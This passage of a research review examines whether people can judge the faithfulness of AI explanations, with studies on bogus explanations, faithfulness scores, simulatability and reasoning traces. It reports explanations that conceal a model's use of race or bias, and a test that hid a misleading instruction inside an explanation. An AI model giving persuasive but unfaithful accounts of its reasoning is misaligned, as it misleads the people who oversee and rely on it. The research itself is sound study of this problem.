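In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each of ten songs, made their choices, then saw the predictions of an AI called "ABBA-cadabra" and could change their answers. The AI did not exist, and the researchers set its predictions to be right half of the time and to contradict the participant often.

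Half of the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. Spillner and colleagues had picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to write the explanation. They call these "bogus explanations".

The experiment does not show that bogus explanations raise stated trust or lower compliance. Seven people with bogus explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten in the group without explanations. When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched only 8% of the time on average. On a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 for people with bogus explanations and −0.55 for the others. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and only 31 of the 80 people filled in the questionnaire.

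*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, gives better evidence that stated trust can differ from behaviour. In it, 300 people judged which university students were likely to drop out. Their reported trust in the AI was only weakly correlated with how often they agreed with it. Results from trust questionnaires, such as Eiband's, are therefore a poor guide to what people would do.

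The comments on the Eurovision explanations are more informative than the scores. Of the 23 participants who commented on plausibility, only two called the explanations implausible. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information, and one noticed that they contradicted each other. Nobody remarked that some explanations cited information the AI did not have. Participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet one explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery" and the upbeat tempo.

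One reason may be that people barely read explanations of answers they already accept. In another experiment on student drop-out, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside an explanation. Of the participants who reached that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They did about as well on the task as people in a laboratory, so they were not clicking at random. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. If people usually behave this way, they will rarely look closely at a false reason for an answer they already accept.

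### Rating one explanation and ranking several

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) collected two kinds of judgment from the same people. They asked 99 participants to imagine being news reporters with an AI helping them with headlines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the responses in 11 styles. Some styles had only a headline, and others included an explanation before or after it. For two styles, the researchers prompted the models to give a deliberately false explanation.

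Participants first rated each response separately, from 1 to 5, on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. The average rating was close to 4, and the style of explanation made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. For trust, the p-value was 0.60, meaning that differences at least as large would appear 60% of the time if style had no effect. Clear differences appeared when participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness. The false explanations ranked below the ordinary ones but above a response with no explanation, only a claim that the assistant had thought carefully.

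A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose every participant finds the ordinary explanation slightly better, and on a fine enough scale would give it 4.1 and the false one 4.0. On a five-point scale they all give both a 4, but when asked to rank the two, they all put the ordinary one first. A ranking can show a difference that doesn't appear in the ratings, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Even when the ranking is unanimous, the difference may be too small to affect what anyone does.

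Seeing two explanations side by side also gives readers information, since they may not notice an irrelevant remark until they see it next to an explanation without one. Outside experiments, people usually see one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are probably the better guide to everyday trust. Rankings still matter because developers commonly use comparisons of this kind to train language models.

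Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary self-explanations were faithful, and they list this among the limitations. Planted-cue tests on other tasks show that this assumption is often false. The ranking therefore compares explanations that a model made up on request with explanations of unknown faithfulness, so it does not show that people can recognise faithfulness when they have something to compare.

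People may have ranked the false explanations lower because they were worse pieces of writing. Several participants said that irrelevant information was a reason for their distrust, and one style of false explanation used random examples to explain the headline. The headlines also varied with the prompt, so some participants may simply have preferred the better headline. Automatic scores of headline quality roughly followed the trust rankings, although most of the differences in quality were not statistically significant.

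### Experts, laypeople and a displayed faithfulness score

Readers who cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness themselves could be shown a measurement of it. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Each explanation was a heat map over an image, shown with an "F-score" between 0 and 1. This score is the share of slightly altered versions of the image on which the explanation's predictions match the model's. It is different from the F1 score, which measures overlap with human rationales. Participants learned that a high F-score meant a faithful explanation.

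Han and colleagues varied the heat map and the F-score independently. The heat map highlighted either the part of the image an expert would look at or an irrelevant part, and the F-score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. After each explanation, participants rated how strongly they would recommend or reject the model, on a scale from −2 to 2.

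There were three tasks, chosen so that the same people could be experts in one and laypeople in another:

- **Male or female monarch butterflies.** The students learned how to tell them apart and the doctors did not.
- **Monarch or viceroy butterflies.** Both groups learned the difference.
- **Pneumonia or a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray.** Nobody got any teaching, so the doctors were the experts.

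This gives four groups of experts and two of laypeople. The table shows how far average recommendations moved, as the range across those groups.

| Change in the explanation | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high F-score | 1.25 to 1.81 | −0.10 to 0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low F-score | 0.95 to 1.47 | 0 to 0.25 |
| High instead of low F-score, relevant region | 0.05 to 0.82 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
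| High instead of low F-score, irrelevant region | −0.11 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.80 |

The experts relied on their own knowledge. The area the heat map highlighted made a large, statistically significant difference to their judgments in all eight comparisons, while the F-score made no significant difference in any. One doctor wrote of caring more about the heat map than any F-score.

Laypeople tended to follow the F-score, but only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. It came from the doctors looking at butterflies they had not learned to tell apart. The students reading X-rays moved in the same direction, but by much less. The evidence that laypeople use a faithfulness score is therefore weak. Still, the doctors paid some attention to the score when they had nothing else to rely on, which suggests that people's use of it depends on what they know about the task rather than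 on their profession.

Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36 to guard against chance findings. They print the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014. The results marked as significant in their tables fit the correct threshold. Under the printed one, three of the eight expert results and the single lay result would not be significant.

Han and colleagues describe the experts' behaviour as a cognitive bias, which is partly fair. A doctor has an excellent reason to reject a model if a *faithful* explanation shows that it relied on the wrong part of the lung, but she should ignore an unfaithful heat map because it is no evidence about the model either way. An ideal reader would therefore respond strongly to the heat map when the score is high and not at all when it is low. Across the four expert groups, the heat map moved recommendations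 by an average of about 1.55 points with a high score and 1.15 with a low one. The experts seem to have discounted unfaithful explanations a little, but far less than they should have.

It is also unclear how well such a score would protect readers in practice. The F-score measures whether an explanation's predictions agree with the model's, which is close to what Lakkaraju and Bastani call fidelity. Their third explanation concealed the model's use of race but agreed with the model's predictions 98.2% of the time, so a reader who had learned to trust high scores would have had another reason to believe it.

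### Deliberately false explanations and naturally unfaithful ones

This design can separate cause from coincidence only if the false explanation replaces a faithful one, and few of these experiments had a faithful one to replace. There was no algorithm behind the diet app or the Eurovision predictions, and Han and colleagues drew their heat maps by hand. The bail experiment is the cleanest because anyone could read the model's rules. Most readers in two small groups approved of that model because of an explanation that hid what they objected to.

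Explanations that researchers deliberately make false may also differ from the ones models produce unprompted. An invented explanation is typically wrong throughout. When a language model leaves a professor's opinion out of its reasoning, the rest of the account may be accurate, which leaves the reader fewer errors to notice.

Experiments with invented explanations may also make readers look better at detecting unfaithfulness than they are, because invented explanations can be less convincing than ordinary unfaithful ones. Spillner and colleagues first gave ChatGPT a song's whole lyrics and asked it to justify a prediction. Its reasons were so sensible that the researchers feared nobody would have any chance of spotting the problem, so they gave it random lines instead to make the explanations *less* plausible. The discarded explanations were probably closer to what people see in ordinary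 use.

The bail experiment, by contrast, could overstate how often explanations mislead people. Its algorithm had a list of which facts the law students wanted to see and which they would not tolerate. An ordinary explanation tool has no such list, so 88% is more likely to show what a determined deceiver can achieve than a typical rate.

Assigning false explanations at random also removes patterns that an experienced user might learn. In practice, unfaithful explanations may cluster on certain tasks, such as questions about social identity or calculations where a model works backwards from a hint. Someone who had used a system for months might come to distrust it on those tasks. Her ratings would then partly track faithfulness, even though she could not judge the faithfulness of any single explanation. Detecting this would require explanations that models wrote in the ordinary way, with a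 human rating and a faithfulness score for each.

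## Studies that compare human ratings with faithfulness scores

Some researchers have collected human ratings and faithfulness scores for the same explanations and computed the correlation between them. The correlation is near 0 if the ratings carry no information about faithfulness. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

### A bacon sandwich in Casablanca

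Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, which includes bacon. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no, although anyone who read its explanation would expect it to answer yes again.

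The explanation is sensible and its facts are right, but it gives the reader a wrong idea of how GPT-4 answers questions about pork. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens:

1. A model answers a yes/no question and explains its answer. The questions come from StrategyQA, a set in which each answer depends on several facts.
2. Language models write ten follow-up questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
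3. People read the explanation and say what it implies the model will answer to each follow-up. They can also say that it implies nothing.
4. The model answers the follow-ups.

Let *C* be the set of follow-ups for which the reader could make a definite guess, *h(x′)* the reader's guess on follow-up *x′*, and *o(x′)* the model's actual answer. Then:

Simulation precision = (1/|*C*|) × Σ 1[*h(x′)* = *o(x′)*], summed over every *x′* in *C*

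The term in square brackets is 1 when the guess matches the answer and 0 when it doesn't. If an explanation supports definite guesses about six questions and the model answers five of them as guessed, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or about 83%.

Readers had to follow the explanation even where it was false. In one of the paper's examples, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, so the reader should guess that the model will also answer yes when asked whether pigs can. If the model does, the explanation is precise, although people would not consider it a good one.

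Each question got four explanations, because Chen and colleagues used two models and had each explain itself in two ways. Their average precision was as follows:

| | Reasoning before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Random guessing would give 50%. To check the method, the researchers also had a model explain the answer it had *not* chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect a badly misleading explanation.

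Other people rated the plausibility of the same explanations. For each question, Chen and colleagues computed the correlation between plausibility and precision across the four explanations, then averaged over all the questions. The average correlation was 0.012 (Pearson) or 0.021 (Spearman), so plausibility ratings were almost useless for identifying which explanation would best predict the model.

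### Whether noise could hide a connection

People disagree about what makes a good explanation, but the raters agreed with each other far more than chance would allow, with a correlation between raters of 0.388 (Pearson) and 0.376 (Spearman). Random disagreement pushes any correlation between ratings and faithfulness scores towards zero. If the raters had answered at random, that correlation would have been near zero however good people are at spotting precise explanations.

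A standard formula shows how much the noise matters:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the precision scores)

Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlation. The agreement between annotators, 0.388, estimates the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that is real and not noise. Noisy ratings reduce a true correlation by a factor equal to the square root of their reliability, here about 0.62. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the precision scores were perfect, the measured correlation would be about 0.31, 25 times the observed figure.

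Noise in the precision scores is harder to rule out. Only about 59% of the follow-up questions allowed a definite guess, so each precision score is based on about six answers. For an explanation with a true precision of 80%, chance alone would typically move the score by about 16 points. The best and worst of the four systems differ by only 7 points on average. Noise of this size could hide a weak connection between plausibility and precision, but it would be less likely to hide a strong one.

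Both scores are also indirect measures. The plausibility raters saw the correct answer, could look up facts online, and judged whether each explanation justified that answer, on a scale of yes, moderate and no. Their ratings are therefore closer to a measure of correctness than of persuasiveness. An explanation of a wrong answer would get a low rating even if an ordinary reader found it convincing. Precision measures simulatability, so it tests faithfulness only indirectly. GPT-4 might have used information about pork to answer the BLT question and then failed to use it in the next one. In that case the explanation was faithful to the first answer, and the mistake was to expect GPT-4 to be consistent.

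GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the correlation analysis with current models. The closest follow-up, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), used the same two models and added Llama 3.3. It found that explanations help people and AI judges predict a model's answers, but it did not set out to test whether more plausible explanations help more. The near-zero correlation is therefore good evidence about two models from 2023, but we don't know how far it applies to current ones.

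Chen and colleagues also infer from it that training on human approval may not make explanations more precise.

### Heat maps over images

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected a much larger set of ratings in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. The set covers 21,100 explanations of image classifiers' decisions, produced with 20 methods. Five annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as whether it matched how they would explain the class themselves (Q1) and whether they could trust it (Q2).

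For the heat-map explanations, the researchers also altered parts of the image and computed a faithfulness score that combines versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because the result can depend on how they alter the image, they tried four methods: black patches, two kinds of random noise, and a more sophisticated technique called ROAD.

| Way of altering the image | Correlation with Q1 (Pearson) | Correlation with Q1 (Spearman) |
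|---|---|---|
| ROAD | 0.029 | −0.047 |
| Black patches | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| Uniform noise | 0.037 | −0.036 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.036 | −0.032 |

The figures for trust (Q2) are nearly identical. With so many ratings, even these tiny correlations are statistically significant, which means only that they are probably not exactly zero. The largest, 0.111, accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ratings. For three of the four methods, the sign depends on which correlation is used.

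The ratings were fairly consistent here too. On Q1, one annotator's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.844 with the most common score for each explanation. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the annotator's own score helps determine the most common one.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also measured each heat map's stability, meaning how little it changed when they added a little noise to the image. The same ratings tended to be lower for maps that changed more (a Spearman correlation of −0.326 on Q1). So the ratings could correlate with a property that a computer had measured separately. They correlated much more strongly with stability than with faithfulness, even though Q1 was about neither.

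The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings and used it to choose the explanation people would probably like best for each image. On a related measure of faithfulness, the chosen explanations averaged 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all methods. This is roughly what one would expect if ratings and faithfulness were only weakly related.

The study has some weaknesses. All 24 annotators were young adults in India. The paper says each annotator rated 147 explanations, but five ratings for each of 21,100 explanations would come to about 4,400 per person. If annotators did rate thousands of heat maps, they may not have looked at each for long. The correlation also pools different images and classifiers. If some images are easier to explain than others, a connection that exists for each single image could disappear in the pooled figure.

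Kazmierczak and colleagues note that earlier work had predicted their result. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) compared computed measures of explanation quality with experiments on people and concluded that these measures do not represent what matters to humans.

### Hate speech and the wrong answer key

In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked people to rate faithfulness directly. Eight participants each looked at 100 posts that BERT, an older language model, had classified as hate speech or not. They saw each post with four kinds of output: BERT's label alone, an explanation from a GPT model alone, a GPT explanation of BERT's label, and a GPT explanation that also used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to identify the words that influenced BERT's label.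 They rated every output for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, for a total of 9,600 ratings.

The correlations between participants' faithfulness ratings and "ground-truth faithfulness" were all below 0.03. Aziz concludes that the participants could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

The ground truth came from HateXplain, a collection of posts in which human annotators marked the words that made a post hateful. The problem is that BERT may have classified the posts on a different basis. Suppose a post contains a slur and the name of a religious group, and BERT's classification depends mainly on the name. An explanation that highlights the slur would count as faithful because it matches the human rationale, while one that correctly highlights the name would count as unfaithful.

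By the usual definitions, overlap with human rationales measures *plausibility*, so the thesis found that two measures of plausibility, ratings and overlap, were unrelated. This fits what Schuff and colleagues found for question-answering systems, but it is little evidence of whether more faithful explanations get higher ratings. The ratings also came from only eight people, who gave 1,200 each, which is a small basis for conclusions about readers in general.

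Another of Aziz's results does not depend on the human rationales. When BERT's classification was wrong, participants' trust was still 96–98% of what it was when the classification was right. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations of wrong answers persuasive. These results show that people failed to notice errors, not that the explanations were unfaithful, since a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation.

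### Results that point the other way

Some comparisons have found that plausibility and faithfulness rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model, each with and without the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Their faithfulness measure looks inside the model with a technique called activation patching:

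1. Run the model on a question and store its internal states.
2. Run it on an altered question that should reverse the answer.
3. Run the altered question again, but copy in one stored state from the first run. If the original answer becomes more likely again, that state mattered.
4. Repeat this for each relevant word and each layer of the network, to get a map of what mattered for the answer.
5. Make a second map in the same way for the explanation.

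The Causal Faithfulness score measures how similar the two maps are. It is high when the answer and the explanation depend on the same internal states.

GPT-4o rated the plausibility of explanations on six criteria, using human-written explanations as a reference. Models with more plausible explanations also scored higher on faithfulness on both tasks where the researchers compared the two scores. The connection was stronger on ComVE, which tests whether a model can spot statements that make no sense, than on e-SNLI, which tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. The larger chat models tended to score highest on both plausibility and faithfulness.

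Yeo and colleagues urge caution because their comparison has only six data points, each representing a whole model. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The ratings came from GPT-4o rather than people. One of its six criteria was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not observe. It might have given higher marks on that criterion to explanations that simply read better.

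Whether the largest chat model ranks as the most faithful also depends on the faithfulness measure. On ComVE, the largest chat model had the highest Causal Faithfulness, at 51 out of 100, and the smallest scored 44. Under CC-SHAP, a rival measure, the smallest scored 98 and the largest 76.

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, compared six small open-weight models on two sets of medical questions. These are their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

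| Model | Plausibility, QPain | Faithfulness, QPain | Plausibility, PubMedQA | Faithfulness, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| MMed-Llama 3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across the six models works out at 0.37 on QPain, a set of questions about managing pain, and 0.79 on PubMedQA, a set about biomedical research. Both are positive, but neither reaches 0.81. Some models also depart widely from the trend. On QPain, BioMistral and Llama 3 are almost equally plausible, but Llama 3's faithfulness score is more than twice as high. Gemma has the highest plausibility on both sets, but its faithfulness is the highest of the six on one and well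 below Llama 3's on the other.

These plausibility scores were also computed rather than assigned by human raters. Each is the average of two scores, one for similarity to an expert's explanation and one for consistency across repeated and reworded prompts. All six models scored above 0.96 for consistency, so nearly all the differences in plausibility come from similarity to the expert's explanation.

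The faithfulness tests partly measure general competence. In one test, the researchers remove key words from the input and check whether the model then answers "Unknown". Meditron did well on this test with the QPain questions because it tends to generate "Unknown" anyway. In another, they give the model an explanation that argues for the opposite answer and check whether its answer changes. A model has to follow an argument to pass, and a model that can do this will probably also write more like an expert.

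The third contrary result does involve people. It comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the infidelity measure. The researchers built two image classifiers so that what each relied on was largely known. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier had learned to rely on the photograph and the other on the caption, because the second had often been trained with a photograph of the wrong animal. Sixteen people saw heat maps made with four methods and guessed which half each classifier was using.

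| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised for low infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The guesses get more accurate as infidelity falls, but only the last method's guesses were better than tossing a coin. Each person made two guesses per method, which makes 32 per method, so the first three rows correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct guesses. The experiment therefore effectively compares the last method with the other three as a group.

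The method that worked had an advantage, because the researchers optimised it for this question by measuring what happened when they changed the left or right half of the picture. Its success still shows that people can learn what a model is using from a faithful, easy-to-read explanation, but not that they would have rated that explanation higher. Someone who saw a heat map highlighting the caption might correctly conclude that the classifier was using the caption, and dislike the explanation for that reason.

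### How both sets of results can be true

Chen and colleagues compared explanations of the same question. Yeo and Shailya and their colleagues compared averages for whole models. The two kinds of comparison can give different results even when both are done correctly. In an example with invented numbers, three models each explain their answers to two questions. People rate the explanations from 0 to 10, and a perfect test of faithfulness scores them from 0 to 100.

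| Model | Question A: rating | Question A: faithfulness | Question B: rating | Question B: faithfulness | Average rating | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 60 | 6 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Middling | 6 | 50 | 7 | 60 | 6.5 | 55 |
| Strong | 8 | 60 | 6 | 80 | 7 | 70 |

On question A, people rate the strong model's explanation twice as high as the weak model's, but the two are equally faithful. On question B, the two explanations get the same rating, but the strong model's is twice as faithful. The correlation between rating and faithfulness is zero on each question. Yet the strong model has the highest average rating and the highest average faithfulness, the weak model has the lowest of both, and the correlation between the averages is 0.85.

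Average ratings and faithfulness scores rise together because the strong model is better at most things, but its more convincing explanations are no more likely to be faithful. A hospital could reasonably use the ratings to choose between these three models, but a doctor could not use them to decide which of three explanations of the same diagnosis to believe.

In real data, a general advantage of stronger models should produce some correlation between human ratings and precision within each question, but it could be very small. GPT-4's explanations were only 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's on average, which is little compared with the differences between individual explanations. If people also slightly preferred GPT-4's explanations, the correlation within a question could easily be as low as 0.01 or 0.02.

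The link between models' averages may also weaken among the best models. Yeo, Shailya and their colleagues compared small models, some of which struggled with the tasks themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which measured how much explanations help to predict a model, found that larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but found no clear trend among the proprietary models. If faithfulness stops improving with general ability while the writing keeps getting better, the averages will no longer rise together.

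Efforts to make explanations more faithful have had mixed effects on plausibility. In one part of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people also judged more faithful explanations to be better and more helpful. In another part, explanations based on interactions between pieces of text did well on most measures, but their comprehensiveness traded off against their agreement with human annotations.

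When nearly every explanation gets full marks, human ratings cannot distinguish the faithful ones, even if people could perceive the difference. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training that makes a model's explanations more consistent with its decisions. Three graduate students rated a sample of 80 explanations, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The researchers only wanted to check that the training had not made the explanations harder to read.

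None of these studies makes quite the comparison that an ordinary user makes. Someone who uses one chatbot every day sees one explanation for each of many questions, and may trust the answers whose explanations convince her most. Chen and colleagues compared several explanations of the same question, which she rarely sees. To test whether her habit is a good one, researchers would need to collect ratings and faithfulness scores for one current model's explanations of many questions, and compute the correlation across questions.

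## Tests of whether readers can predict or reconstruct what a model did

A rating records a reader's opinion of an explanation. Researchers can also test how much readers have understood by giving them a task with a right answer. In some studies, people read an explanation and predict how the model will answer a related question. In another, they read a reasoning trace and pick out the earlier sentence that a later one depended on.

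### Whether ratings show which explanations help

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected ratings and predictions from the same 32 students, who had all studied some computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified lines from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people by whether they earned over $50,000 a year.

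The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME scores the words or facts that pushed the prediction up or down. Anchor gives a rule that is usually enough to produce the prediction. A prototype explanation shows a similar example that the network has learned, and a decision-boundary explanation edits the input bit by bit until the prediction flips. The fifth combined the other four.

The students predicted the networks' outputs first without explanations and then with them, so the gain in accuracy measures how much the explanations helped. The networks were right on only half of the inputs, so nobody could predict the outputs well just by working out the correct answers. The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

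| Explanation | Film reviews: rating | Film reviews: gain in points | Incomes: rating | Incomes: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
| All four combined | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

Each gain is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, and only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant. The combined explanations got the second-highest rating on both tasks, but they hardly helped on incomes. Across the five kinds of explanation, the correlation between ratings and gains is about 0.5 on each task. With only five data points, it would have to reach 0.88 to be significant.

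Hase and Bansal also checked, answer by answer, whether students were more likely to predict correctly with explanations they rated highly, as they should be if ratings show which explanations help. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 on incomes.

These ranges include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predict success. But they also include effects large enough to make ratings very useful, such as a gain of 5 points per step, which would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings. Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out an association. Chen and colleagues' near-zero correlation between plausibility and simulation precision is better evidence on this point.

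Explanations often fail this kind of test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which visual explanations did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures.

### More confidence but hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth ran a similar test with a language model. They showed 28 student volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The participants then made predictions while also seeing GPT-4's explanation. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

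Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each phase had 700 predictions, so the gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, because the phase with explanations always came second. An empty explanation, like the one Eiband and colleagues used, would have helped separate the effect of the content from the effect of having something to read.

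Accuracy depended heavily on the follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts to the original question, people were right 76% of the time without an explanation and 82% with one. When it reversed an assumption, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss. One such question was whether, if France had a president instead of a king, the president would visit Berlin.

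The participants' comments help explain the mixed results. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Some explanations made predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but not diagnostic, which can lead someone to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

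Explanations seemed to help language models much more than people. Average accuracy rose by about 31 points when GPT-3.5 was the reader and by about 15 points when GPT-4.1 was. But the models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people had to guess every time. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-3.5 attempted many more questions, but its accuracy on those it attempted changed by only −3 to 7 points, depending on the type of question and explanation. Much of its gain therefore came from attempting more questions, which is similar to the rise in people's confidence.

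When people and a model judge answered the same questions, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Results obtained with a model judge may therefore not hold for people.

### Explanations that help other models predict

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the largest test of this kind, used five language models as predictors instead of human readers. It tested 18 other models on 7,000 pairs of related questions. Most of the questions came from real records, such as those of heart patients or employees who might leave their jobs. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two facts, for example the patient's age and cholesterol.

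Each predictor saw the tested model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Scores by subject ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about car accidents to 42.8% on diagnosing diabetes.

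The explanations might have produced these gains simply by describing how any sensible person would diagnose heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from a different family.

| Family of the tested model | Normalised gain with its own explanation | Normalised gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
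| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped more than borrowed ones in every family, which is evidence that they contain some information an outsider lacks. But the borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. The models that wrote them had no access to what the tested model computed, so most of the gain does not require self-knowledge. The borrowed explanations may still have been roughly accurate, since models with similar training could reach the same diagnosis for the same reasons.

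The study also counted cases where all five predictors got the answer wrong after seeing the explanation. This happened in about 7% of cases for the frontier models of the time, with Gemini 3 Flash lowest at 5.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 highest at 8.8%. Among the smallest models, the figure was 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, but anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that the model would continue straight again.

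Some of these failures probably come from random variation between runs, which even a perfect explanation cannot predict. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8%. The explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

Among predictions about income, misleading cases were more common when the two questions differed in the person's education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This does not contradict Matton and colleagues' finding that explanations can hide social bias, because their questions were deliberately ambiguous and the questions here were not. The result suggests that models are also poor at describing how they use ordinary, relevant facts.

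### Finding the sentence that mattered

A reader who correctly predicts what a model does has a workable idea of the model, but may not understand how it reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this understanding more directly in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* by asking whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones.

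To find out which sentences did, the researchers deleted them one at a time:

1. Choose a target sentence in the model's trace.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else before the target.
3. Have the model continue from there, and take the first sentence it generates.
4. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the target, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

In symbols, let *q* be the question, let *s₁, …, sₜ₋₁* be the sentences before the target *sₜ*, and let *M* be the next sentence that the model generates. The target depends on an earlier sentence *s꜀* if

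*M*(*q*, *s₁, …, sₜ₋₁* without *s꜀*) differs in meaning from *M*(*q*, *s₁, …, sₜ₋₁*)

The researchers set the model to always choose the most likely next word, so that random variation could not change the sentence. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases. They checked 200 of its judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

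One problem is about James, who runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each of 60 metres. The target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose among four earlier sentences:

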